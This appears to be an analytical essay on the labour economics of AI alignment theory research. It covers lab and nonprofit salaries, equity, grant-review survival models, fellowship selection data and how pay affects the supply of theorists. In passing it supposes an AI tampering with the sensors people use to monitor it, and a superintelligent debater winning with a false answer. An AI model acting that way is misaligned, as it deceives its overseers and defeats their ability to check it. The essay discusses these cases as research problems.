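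Google DeepMind's salaries start lower. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offered $174,000 to $253,000. A much more senior post, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), offered $262,000 to $365,000 and a target bonus of 25 per cent.

Universities pay less than any of the labs. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) offered $124,200 to $156,000 for a one-year post in AI safety. This is the nearest comparison for an assistant professor's pay, which depends heavily on the discipline. A philosopher or pure mathematician may well earn less than Berkeley's computer science division pays. The job site Ladders gives a rough, unofficial range of $69,000 to $109,000 for a physics postdoc.

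The fellowship rates at Dovetail and Principia come to about $80,000 to $100,000 for a full year, although Dovetail pays its fellows for only ten weeks. For grants, the lower figure in the table is what John Wentworth expected to earn in 2021. The upper figure is the annualised value of the Long-Term Future Fund's three-month grant in 2025 for research on AI governance.

| Position | Annual pay, without shares | Shares |
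|---|---|---|
| Grant-funded theorist | $90,000–180,000, if funded all year | No |
| Theory fellow | $80,000–100,000, annualised | No |
| Postdoc | $69,000–109,000 | No |
| University research scientist in AI safety (UC Berkeley) | $124,200–156,000 | No |
| Theorist, Alignment Research Center | $150,000–400,000 | No |
| Theorist, Resolution, levels 3 to 5 | $236,000–451,000 | No |
| Experimenter, FAR.AI | $120,000–190,000 | No |
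| Experimenter, METR | $258,000–341,000 | No |
| Alignment researcher, Google DeepMind | $174,000–365,000, plus any bonus | Yes |
| Alignment researcher, OpenAI | $250,000–500,000 | Yes |
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic | $350,000–500,000 | Yes |

Among salaried researchers, pay depends more on the employer than on whether the work is theoretical. Resolution's lowest salary is $46,000 above FAR.AI's highest, and METR's lowest is above the top of Google DeepMind's range for engineers. Most of the theorists who earn much less have no employer.

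Location explains part of the pay gap. Most of these jobs are in or near San Francisco, where housing is very expensive, while a grantee can live almost anywhere. Resolution considers remote work only in exceptional cases, and pays remote engineers at levels 3 to 6 about 60 per cent of the Berkeley rate, starting at $141,000.

### Shares

Resolution pays well for a nonprofit but says it won't match the labs' equity. Like other nonprofits, it has no shares to give.

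OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). After adjusting for inflation, that was about six times what Google's employees received when that company went public. But the average covers about 4,000 people in all kinds of jobs, and a few very large packages can raise it substantially, so a typical alignment researcher may have received much less.

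Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. At the closing price, the average option was worth about $94. Hill.com, which tracks the shares of private companies, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in equity. About 600 held more than $100 million.

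Much of this wealth is still on paper. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* notes that eligible staff could sell at most 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. It also reports that joining early mattered more than being senior. A theorist who joined Anthropic now could not expect the same gain, because another 33-fold rise in the shares would value the company at about $42 trillion.

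Current stock expenses are a better guide to what new staff receive. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* estimates that Anthropic's stock expenses were $1.1 billion in one quarter of 2026, or about $208,000 per employee. This excludes restricted stock units, which are promised shares that employees usually earn over four years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for these units. That averages about $4.5 million per employee, although individual awards must vary enormously.

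Unvested shares also make leaving a lab expensive, because a researcher who switches to theory gives them up along with the salary. Anthropic had lost very few staff by the time it went public, according to IBTimes UK.

### Ten years on grants or at a lab

Suppose a researcher could either do theory on grants or take an alignment job at a lab, and would stay for ten years. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

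- Pay keeps up with inflation but does not otherwise rise.
- Grants pay $100,000 a year, and gaps between them add up to one year in ten.
- A grantee needs $1.30 to match $1 of salary, the middle of Oliver Habryka's range for the costs of self-employment.
- The lab pays $350,000 a year, the bottom of Anthropic's current range.
- The totals are before income tax and ignore returns on savings.

The grantee receives nine payments of $100,000, which are worth about as much as $692,000 in salary. The lab researcher earns $3.5 million. The table adds two possible values for shares and two levels at Resolution.

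| Career | Ten-year total | Advantage over grants |
|---|---|---|
| Theory on grants | $0.7 million | – |
| Theory at Resolution, level 3 | $2.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Theory at Resolution, level 4 | $3.5 million | $2.8 million |
| Lab, salary only | $3.5 million | $2.8 million |
| Lab, plus $200,000 a year in shares | $5.5 million | $4.8 million |
| Lab, plus $1.5 million a year in shares | $18.5 million | $17.8 million |

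The $200,000 figure is deliberately cautious, since Anthropic spent about that much per employee in a single quarter. The $1.5 million figure is OpenAI's average for 2025, and a researcher can't count on receiving it ten years in a row.

Taxes and living costs would narrow the gap. If the lab researcher paid 40 per cent of her income in tax and the grantee paid 25 per cent, the difference in salary alone would fall from $2.8 million to $1.6 million. If the grantee lived somewhere cheaper and Resolution's 60 per cent ratio measured the saving, her pre-tax total would be worth about $1.2 million in Berkeley, leaving a gap of about $2.3 million.

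At level 4, Resolution pays almost exactly the same salary as the lab in this example, so a researcher there would miss out only on the shares. But Resolution does not have ten years of funding, and someone who lost a job there after three years might return to grants.

The salary gap adds up to about $840,000 over three years, which is about as long as Geoffrey Irving thinks it will most likely take to reach superintelligence. A theorist who spent five years on grants before joining a lab would give up about $1.4 million, assuming a lab would still hire her.

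Some theorists could never have gotten a job at an AI lab. Richard Möhn left alignment for software work after four years, so a programmer's salary is a better measure than a lab salary of the pay he gave up. Theorists who are also good at experiments give up the most, because the labs are most eager to hire them.

### How prestige carries over to the next job

A job can also help a researcher get better jobs later. Two researchers on the same salary may have very different prospects if only one has well-known papers, a famous employer and influential referees.

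Researchers get personal credit for citations, which strangers can easily count. OpenAI's alignment science team wants to publish some of its results, and has studied how to train models to confess their mistakes. Many people work on similar models and could cite such a paper, far more than could cite one on agent foundations.

A famous employer's name helps recruiters who cannot judge the research, because it shows that a selective company once hired the candidate. It also helps outside AI safety, where a dean or a bank will recognise OpenAI but probably not Dovetail or the Long-Term Future Fund. The name matters less where candidates have to show what they can do. METR evaluates applicants mainly through work tests, and Anthropic does not require formal credentials. A former OpenAI researcher might get an interview more easily at either but would still have to pass it.

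Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, but they keep skills that other employers want. OpenAI, for example, looks for strong practical experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models. Researchers can describe this kind of experience to another lab without revealing any secrets.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the labs study future AI systems mainly by training models as similar to them as possible. Researchers outside the labs can instead run small experiments designed to reproduce a problem they expect later, or describe the future system mathematically. Theorists therefore lose less than experimenters by working outside a lab.

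One important theoretical problem came from an experiment that needed no advanced model. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater might sense that something was wrong, but the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Researchers still have no good solution to this problem, which could let a superintelligent system win a debate with a false answer. The problem is also easy to express in a mathematical model, so a theorist can work on it without a lab's computers.

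Well-known colleagues can write references, co-author papers and later become co-founders. Irving and Paul Christiano both used reputations they had built at the labs to lead theoretical research elsewhere. At OpenAI, Christiano originated reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He has also headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to his Alignment Journal biography. Both men were unusually successful, and an ordinary member of a large lab team would have less of a reputation to draw on.

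Resolution can already give theorists well-known colleagues and a good deal of computing power, although it plans no large training runs. It is six months old, so its name on a CV will not yet mean much to people outside the field.

### What a theorist can offer after five years

A researcher who has spent five years on the tiling problem might have two peer-reviewed papers, a few dozen forum posts and no experiments. She can prove theorems, read difficult mathematics and turn a vague worry into a definition. If she has kept in touch with people in the field, she also has people who can give her a reference.

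Resolution would value most of this. It wants people who can find important questions where the concepts and criteria for success are still unclear. The Alignment Research Center would be interested in her mathematics, especially if it could judge her from her papers without a trial period.

Nonprofits that do experiments want some of the same abilities. METR looks for researchers who can turn a confusing or badly posed question into a useful framework. FAR.AI wants people who can explore new directions where it is hard to tell whether they are making progress. But METR also wants researchers who know how experiments at the frontier succeed and fail, and FAR.AI's application process starts with a 72-minute programming assessment and ends with a paid trial of one or two weeks.

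The theorist's weaknesses would matter most at the labs. Anthropic looks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some experience of empirical AI research. It conducts every interview for its alignment science job in Python. It also favours people who prefer fast, collaborative projects to long periods of work alone, which is how many theorists have had to work. OpenAI wants someone who can take an unclear question about a model's behaviour, choose a hypothesis, build and run the experiment, and decide what the result supports. The theorist has practised only the beginning of that process.

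Neither lab rules her out. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. OpenAI's alignment science team values mathematical rigour and counts success in mathematics contests as evidence of ability. She could also publish one or two small experiments during those five years, which might add little to her theory but would give a lab something to evaluate.

An experimenter can move into theory much more easily than a theorist can move into empirical work. After five years at Anthropic, an experimenter could apply to OpenAI, METR or FAR.AI with roughly the skills they ask for. She might also have enough savings to try theory for several years without a grant. If she decided she had no talent for it, her programming would be a little out of date but still useful.

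### Which academics move to industry

In a 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society*, Roman Jurowetzki, Daniel Hain, Kevin Wirtz and Stefano Bianchini used data from nearly seven million papers to model how likely AI researchers were to move from universities to companies in the following year. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) cite the study's finding that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations.

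A hundredfold difference is consistent with most young stars staying. If one in 5,000 veterans moved each year, for example, one in 50 young stars would. The ratio also reflects differences in both career length and citations. Comparing young stars with equally young but less cited colleagues would better show how much citations matter.

The result is consistent with companies paying most for people who have already proved themselves and still have long careers ahead, but it does not show that the researchers moved for money. Moving could also give them computing power, data and well-known colleagues, and companies may have approached them while ignoring the veterans. A study based on papers could miss people who stopped publishing after they joined a company.

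Highly cited researchers are at greatest risk of leaving, and few alignment theorists are highly cited, since five years of work on agent foundations seldom produces such a record. Companies may therefore compete less for alignment theorists, but they compete directly for the young mathematicians and computer scientists whom those theorists would like to recruit. Schneier and Sanders mention a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher, a co-founder of a company that trained AI agents to use computers. Hardly anyone will receive such an offer, but it may influence what talented students decide to learn.

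### Why some researchers accept lower pay

Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay that people give up to take a more attractive job. It is hard to measure by comparing different people, because the best scientists often have both higher salaries and more freedom. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if scientists give up no pay for freedom.

Scott Stern dealt with this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologists, which holds the applicant's ability constant. Offers that gave the scientist more opportunity to take part in open science, for example by publishing, tended to pay less. Schneier and Sanders estimate that industry research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20 per cent less than similar jobs that prohibit it.

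A discount of that size would reduce a lab salary of $350,000 to $280,000. Resolution's level 3 salary is 33 per cent below the lab's, so a theorist would need to value the work somewhat more than Stern's biologists appear to have valued publishing. In the ten-year example, the grantee gives up about 80 per cent. The freedom to publish cannot explain a loss that large, especially as alignment teams at the labs publish too. A grantee mainly gains the freedom to choose the problem, which Stern's result does not value separately. The biologists were also choosing between jobs, so none of them faced the risk that a fund would not renew a grant in six months.

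Even so, a large gap in pay may not deter everyone. A discount estimated from many job offers is a poor guide to what the person who cares most about a particular problem would accept, and a small field can survive on a few such people. Money also becomes less important to many people once they can afford a home and a family. Someone who already has savings may prefer spending ten years on a problem they think about anyway to earning a second million dollars.

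Fear of dying from AI is a fairly weak motive for accepting lower pay to work on theory. Suppose a researcher values her own life at $6.5 million and sees a 5 per cent chance that her work will lower her risk of death from AI by five percentage points. The expected benefit to her is 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million, or about $16,000. That would be less than one month's difference in pay between a grant and a lab job that also paid well in shares. Fear of dying may not even favour theory, because she might reduce the risk just as much by working at the lab. People who accept a large pay cut to work on theory are more likely to do so because they care about other people's lives and think theory helps more, or because they enjoy the research.

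### Mathematicians who work on alignment

Some very successful mathematicians have chosen to work on alignment. Jacob Tsimerman, who is on OpenAI's safety team, won the Fields Medal for research in arithmetic geometry, including the proof of the André–Oort conjecture, a central problem in that subject. According to the Alignment Journal, his recent research includes a classification of possible AI catastrophes, written with Andrew Critch. OpenAI evidently saw a use for a pure mathematician, and Tsimerman was able to accept while remaining a professor at the University of Toronto.

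Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford founded and leads a team at Google DeepMind, and his interests include mathematical models of the risk of misalignment. Irving's complaint that the labs hardly do any theory therefore describes their priorities, but there are exceptions. Both men, however, have professorships and had established themselves in other subjects, so their cases are weak evidence about whether a lab would hire someone whose whole record is five years of agent foundations.

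Daniel Murfet took a greater risk when he gave up his tenured post for alignment theory. But his significant earlier contributions to algebraic geometry would help him return to mathematics if the new work failed. Someone who went straight from university into agent foundations would not have that option.

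## How short reviews and hiring filters favour quick results

A theorist who accepts low pay still has to persuade someone to renew her grant or hire her, often within a year. John Wentworth thinks that repeated funding and hiring decisions like these have changed what the whole field works on. In his December 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that most alignment researchers work on problems where progress is easy, even if solving them would do little to prevent a catastrophe. He compares them to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

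### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth explains the process with two invented researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees. Each gets a short grant or a fellowship. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the report. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He produces some small, visible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

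Wentworth believes Bob has done nothing about any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives. Bob's funders can easily see that he has produced something, but they can hardly measure whether it matters. If Alice had stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had no results and stopped paying her. After many such decisions, most people left in the field work on easier problems, even if nobody intended this.

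Carol turns away from the hard problem without any pressure from a funder. She starts on the same problem as Alice and realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. People could then miss a failure and would have no reliable feedback for training. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. She may later justify this by assuming the difficulty away or by hoping that future AI systems will deal with it. More often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

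Wentworth also applies the argument to the labs. He imagines a chief executive who wants to be the first to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two thinkers and adopts the ideas of the one whose view can be reconciled with building it. A lab that chooses its strategy this way will also tend to hire people whose research fits that strategy.

Alice works on a hard problem and Bob on an easier one, and Wentworth says explicitly that theorists are not the only people who make progress on hard problems. His argument matters for alignment theory because theorists usually take longer to produce something a funder can see. He also concedes that the same selection would happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, so his argument can explain why a field has few people like Alice without showing that it needs more of them.

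Some readers rejected Wentworth's description of the field. One thought he had dismissed both research topics too quickly, since theoretical objections to a method do not show that a patchwork of imperfect methods would fail. Another estimated that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the central problem. This reader doubted that people turn away as Carol does, arguing that colleagues reward anyone who points out an important new difficulty. A third recalled that five years earlier researchers had said almost openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends. All of this is anecdotal, as is Wentworth's account.

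### Selection by funders and self-selection

A funder could keep Alice in the field by giving her more time instead of ending her grant. More time might not help Carol, who changes the subject within seconds of seeing the difficulty.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at American research universities how they would change their work if they received a hypothetical grant, whose size and length varied at random. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on professors without tenure. Making a grant 15 to 30 per cent longer or larger changed the probability of choosing a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have it for another year.

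Myers and Tham concluded that the design of grants affects who applies more than it affects what recipients do. The professors in their study were describing what they expected to do, and all of them already had academic posts. Lengthening a grant from six months to eighteen is also a much bigger change than the 15 to 30 per cent that Myers and Tham considered realistic. Still, if longer grants encourage risk only in people with secure jobs, Carol may need a secure job as well as a longer grant.

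Funders seem to select against risk in at least one large scheme. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes research which found that applicants to the European Research Council were less likely to win funding if they had published risky work. This was true even of applicants with highly cited papers.

However, selection does not always work against risky research. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) simulated a community of 100 research groups. Conservative groups succeeded 80 per cent of the time, earning one unit of credit each time. Risk-taking groups succeeded much less often but earned more when they did. In each round, an old group closed, and the group with the most credit in a random sample produced a new one, as when a successful professor's student gets a job.

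In one set of simulations, risk-taking won as often as conservative science when a risky success earned ten units, even though the average risk-taking group earned less than a conservative one. The best risk-taking groups succeeded up to 18 per cent of the time and earned about 1.8 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative group. The top-earning groups produced the successors, so the many failures among the other risk-takers had little effect on the outcome. Stronger competition helped the risk-takers even more.

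In O'Connor's simulation, risk-taking did worse when students could not inherit their supervisor's chance of success and had to start again with an uncertain project. This is a difficulty in agent foundations, which has few established methods for a mentor to pass on. The simulation omits the short period in which young scientists have to publish something to get a job, and O'Connor notes that this pressure might favour dependable projects. A researcher on six-month grants is under that pressure all the time. A funder who compared whole careers might well choose some theorists, but one who wants a result every six months will rarely find any who qualify.

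### Three reviews or one

The size of this effect depends on what the reviews demand. Suppose that in six months an empirical project produces a result with probability 0.5 and a theory project with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented. A funder reviews each project every six months and stops paying unless there is a new result. The chance of passing three reviews is then:

- empirical project: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent
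- theory project: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent

If the funder instead waits eighteen months and asks for a single result, a project fails only if it produces nothing in all three periods:

- empirical project: 1 − 0.5³ = 88 per cent
- theory project: 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent

The table adds a more lenient version of the six-month reviews, in which the funder also renews half of the projects with no new result. The last column assumes that equal numbers of theory and empirical projects start.

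| Rule | Empirical projects that survive | Theory projects that survive | Theory's share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New result at each of three reviews | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Three reviews, half of failures forgiven | 42% | 17% | 28% |
| One result within eighteen months | 88% | 27% | 24% |

Under the strictest rule, theory almost disappears within eighteen months, even though the funder applies the same standard to everyone. Forgiving half of the failures raises theory's share about as much as waiting for a single review. A funder who cannot commit money for eighteen months could therefore still keep many theorists by accepting good explanations of why they have no result yet.

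The strictest rule is an extreme case, and some funders are more lenient. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, kept renewing Alexander Turner's grants despite one manager's doubts about his research directions.

The model assumes that a theorist has the same chance of success in every six-month period, regardless of earlier results. Real researchers learn, so a theorist's chances may be much better in the third period than in the first. Success also tends to continue, because a good researcher with a good problem is likely to have more than one result. Both effects would raise the number of theorists who survive. Researchers may also change their projects to suit the reviews, which would lower that number, but the model doesn't include this.

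The model's main limitation is that it counts results without weighing their value. Over eighteen months, a fully funded empirical project produces 1.5 results on average and a theory project 0.3, so the two are equally valuable if a theory result is worth five times as much as an empirical one. If it is worth only twice as much, a funder who loses all the theorists loses very little. If it is worth fifty times as much, a funder using the strictest rule loses most of the value. Wentworth and his critics disagree about this number, and no review of past output can settle it.

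### What employers and funders want

Evidence about actual preferences comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS, the mentoring programme. In the 2024 round, yams, Jones and colleagues, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, drew on 31 interviews and sorted researchers into three types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next.
- Connectors develop original ideas that link theory to experiments, and may start a new line of research.
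- Amplifiers manage people and projects.

A theorist in agent foundations is closest to a Connector, although most Connectors can also design and run experiments.

Most organisations wanted Iterators. Small ones showed very little interest in hiring another Connector, because their founder was usually a Connector pursuing his or her own idea. Academics valued Connectors more. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, but would prefer proposals on a few existing directions to "a profusion of speculative new agendas". This is more direct evidence of selection by funders than Wentworth's story about Bob, and it suggests that the selection was deliberate.

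Funders may have had good reasons to favour quick results. One interviewee complained that many people with big ideas did not have very good ones. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors often take a long time to produce anything useful, and the most reliable way to recognise a good one is for several experts to talk with them over weeks. A funder with hundreds of applications cannot do that for each applicant.

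MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. By then the main constraint was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Organisations with enough money to hire juniors could not train them, so they looked for people who needed little supervision. One interviewee remarked that every professor calls their students brilliant. Interviewees found it most persuasive to have worked with the candidate or to hear a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews or even publications.

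This weakens the hope that a new journal will let strangers judge an alignment theorist by her papers. It also favours people who have worked on an established researcher's agenda, since that researcher can describe how they work. Someone who has spent two years alone on a new idea may have nobody to ask for a reference.

Employers still mostly wanted Iterators, as in 2024, but a majority of the technical organisations now expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. The 2024 interviewees had made no consistent prediction about future needs. The new report describes Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms. This description is broader than the old one and fits a theorist in agent foundations better.

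Neither round was a quantitative survey, and an employer's forecast does not guarantee a job. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the second report's author said that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that the three types were still useful but the emphasis was shifting. A theorist who relied on the forecast would have to support herself until about the end of 2027 to find out whether it was right.

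### Fellowships

Because employers want to see people at work before hiring them, many newcomers now enter the field through a fellowship. According to an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year. That is three to four times the number of people McAleese counted in technical AI safety in 2025. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

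A person's overall chance of a place is higher than these low rates, because people apply to several programmes. If each had a 3 per cent acceptance rate and the decisions were independent, someone who applied to ten would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one place. But a person with an unusual agenda might find only two programmes with a suitable mentor, which would reduce the chance to 6 per cent, however many places the other programmes offered.

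Figures from MATS for summer 2026 give some idea of whether theorists do worse in selection. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7 per cent. Applicants could choose more than one research track, so some are counted in both columns below.

| Stage | Theory | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Reached review by mentors | 229 (33.3%) | 638 (37.9%) |
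| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 75 (10.9%) | 147 (8.7%) |
| Received an offer | 36 (5.2%) | 107 (6.4%) |

Theory applicants to MATS were only slightly less likely than empirical applicants to receive an offer, and were more likely to get onto a mentor's list. Once on a list, 48 per cent of theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73 per cent of empirical applicants, possibly because the theory mentors had fewer places. These figures do not support the idea that MATS rejects theorists early in the selection process. However, some of the 36 may have joined an empirical project, and theory at MATS includes much more than agent foundations.

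A theorist who applied for empirical work would have faced a less favourable test. The MATS formula for scoring those applicants gave mathematics a weight of 7 per cent and machine learning engineering 17.5 per cent. Research skills made up half of the score, but applicants whose experience was distant from the chosen subjects kept only 60 per cent of those points, so someone with otherwise perfect marks would have lost 20 points out of 100.

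Such filters may not identify good researchers well. MATS (2026) compared several years of applications with mentors' later ratings and found that the information in an application explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Among references, those from AI safety organisations were most closely associated with selection. Outsiders are therefore at a disadvantage when applying to the programmes that could give them such a reference, and a rejection is weak evidence about their ability.

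Fellows who do get in have about three months to impress a future employer. Employers told MATS that this was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Some wanted to observe fellows for longer, while others suggested four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but leave even less time for research.

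One mentor at MATS described a conflict between what is good for the research and what is good for the fellow's career. Even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking, the fellows' careers benefit most from a project that other people can easily assess. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety and writing a few blog posts, and considered this useful preparation. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose people who would be happy to do the same. A fellow on such a project still has to compete with everyone else for an extension or a job.

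### The case for quick feedback

Alice may have been right to leave. In Wentworth's own story, she correctly recognises that she is making no progress and moves to work that may suit her better. Another year of funding could have wasted both the money and her time. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) criticises how competitive funding treats risky research, but it recommends that funding systems help people abandon fruitless ideas quickly.

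How strongly a lack of results counts against an idea depends on the kind of work. Suppose that half of all theory projects are sound, with a 20 per cent chance of a result every six months, and the rest never produce one. The average chance is then 10 per cent, as before. After six months without a result, the probability that a project is sound falls from 50 to 44 per cent, and after eighteen months to 34 per cent. Now suppose that sound empirical projects have an 80 per cent chance of a result and poor ones 20 per cent. A single failure then lowers the probability that a project is sound from 50 to 20 per cent.

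In this example, stopping every project at its first failure saves the funder about 16 per cent on each empirical result and about 10 per cent on each theory result, compared with paying for the full eighteen months. But the rule also ends more than 99 per cent of the sound theory projects by the third review. Ending them matters a great deal if a theorist needs years of continuous work to reach the important result, as Alex Altair expects, but not if new projects can replace them equally well.

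The better argument for quick feedback is that theorists can be wrong for a long time without noticing. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that most fields have made little progress without a constant supply of new evidence, and that reasoning alone is very unlikely to solve alignment in advance. Funders have trouble spotting the mistakes too. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, people are fairly good at evaluating empirical alignment research because it resembles normal science, but much worse at evaluating conceptual research, which they mostly have to judge by thinking about whether it is right.

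If funders stop asking for visible results, they often end up judging theorists by reputation and references. A newcomer whose work produces quick results can show ability within six months without knowing anybody, while an unknown theorist with an equally good idea needs an influential person to vouch for her. Quick results may be the fairest test available to newcomers, even if they are a poor measure of importance.

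The history of AI gives some support to both sides. One reader of Wentworth's post compared him to the language researchers who dismissed large neural networks as shallow pattern matching, unrelated to real understanding. The networks turned out to be a large part of the answer. But the same reader recalled that several of the most important papers on making these networks larger attracted little attention when they came out, so the field's immediate reaction was a bad guide to their value.

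Rohin Shah, who leads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, thinks theorists could do more to make their work useful to experimenters. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk he gave that March, in which he argued that many theoretical proposals had little connection with how companies train and deploy AI systems. He advised theorists to study topics that practitioners care about, make testable predictions, offer concrete solutions, and consider how much computing power a solution needs and how hard it is to implement.

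Shah told Wiblin in a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that the outside research his team had learned most from was Redwood Research's work on control, which is partly conceptual. The team already planned to monitor its AI systems. Redwood contributed a distinction between models that developers can trust and models they cannot, and a way to compare the safety and usefulness of different monitoring schemes. Shah expected arguments of this kind to become the main case for the safety of Google's Gemini models in the medium term. So a good idea from outside can influence a lab quickly if the lab can see how to use it.

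Shah's advice follows from his expectation that researchers will notice most dangers early enough to study them in existing systems, looking about a year ahead, and will fix them with fairly ordinary machine learning research. If he is right, a theory that nobody can test or use soon is a poor use of effort. Wentworth thinks the hardest problems involve systems that can corrupt the feedback researchers rely on, as in the case that stopped Carol. If so, experiments on today's models might favour theories that describe those models well but fail later. Shah's criteria are a good guide to what a lab will adopt, but they are less reliable for judging what it would need if he is wrong.

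A funder who is unsure which of them is right can still review theorists every six months if it asks for work that theory can produce in that time, such as a sharper definition, a counterexample to an earlier proposal, or a prediction that an experimenter could test. Alice could have written up why eliciting latent knowledge is so hard and which approaches fail, and her funders could have judged whether it would help the next person get further.

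## How far the incentives explain the small number of theorists

Kinder reviews would keep more theorists in the field, and better pay and more jobs would presumably attract others. The number attracted would depend on how many capable people are already close to choosing the work, and on whether low pay is stopping them.

### The choice to become a theorist

Economists model the choice of a career as a comparison. A person becomes a theorist if

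pay + security + prestige + exit options + interest > value of the best alternative

where every term is in dollars a year. Exit options are the other jobs she could move to later. Interest covers both her enjoyment and her belief that the work will do some good, so it falls if she expects the research to fail or to come too late.

A mathematician might be able to earn $350,000 a year at a frontier lab, excluding shares. For her, the insecurity, low prestige and poor exit options of living on grants might together be as bad as losing $80,000 a year, and she might be willing to give up $120,000 a year to work on theory instead of the lab's problems. A $100,000 grant would then be worth $140,000 to her (100 − 80 + 120), so she would take the lab job. At Resolution, the drawbacks might be only as bad as losing $20,000. A level 3 offer, which pays $236,000, would then be worth $336,000 to her,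 and she would narrowly refuse it. A level 4 offer, which pays $346,000, would be worth $446,000, and she would accept it.

A pay rise changes the decisions only of people who are nearly undecided about whether to work on theory. It makes no difference to someone who finds the subject dull, or to someone like Abram Demski, who went back to his research after he lost his salary and before he had found any funding. A pay rise also matters only if somebody offers the work. However many people want to be theorists, funders and employers limit how many can earn an income from theory.

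### What a pay rise would buy

Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the number of people willing to do a job when its pay rises by one per cent. Suppose 40 people are willing to work as theorists at current pay, and funders raise that pay by 50 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, the number willing rises by 100 per cent (2 × 50), to 80. If it is 0.2, the number rises by 10 per cent, to 44.

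| | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists after the rise | 80 | 44 |
| Total pay | $12 million | $6.6 million |
| Increase in total pay | $8 million | $2.6 million |
| Cost of each additional theorist | $200,000 | $650,000 |

If the higher elasticity is right, money is the main constraint, and funders can remove it fairly cheaply. If the lower one is right, the constraint is people, because $2 million of the extra $2.6 million goes to the 40 theorists who would have done the work anyway. The extra pay might make them stay longer, but a funder who wanted more theorists would do better to pay for training and mentors, and one who wanted more theory could fund assistants and computing power for the existing theorists.

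A third possibility is that qualified people already want to do this work at current pay, in which case funders would only have to create posts. MATS turned away most of its theory applicants in summer 2026, but nobody knows how many of those it rejected could do good theory.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates an average elasticity of 2.85 for the labour market as a whole, from how employment shifted when automation changed wages in different occupations. At that elasticity, the 50 per cent rise would produce about 97 theorists. But most occupations take less time to learn than research in mathematical logic. For the next year or two, funders can choose only among people who already have the training, so the elasticity is probably much lower than it would be over ten years, when students could respond to the higher pay.

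### What it costs to make scientists change subject

Most people who could quickly become alignment theorists are working on something else, so the money needed to draw researchers from other subjects matters more than the average across all jobs. The best estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), which studied how biomedical scientists responded to targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for projects on a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse.

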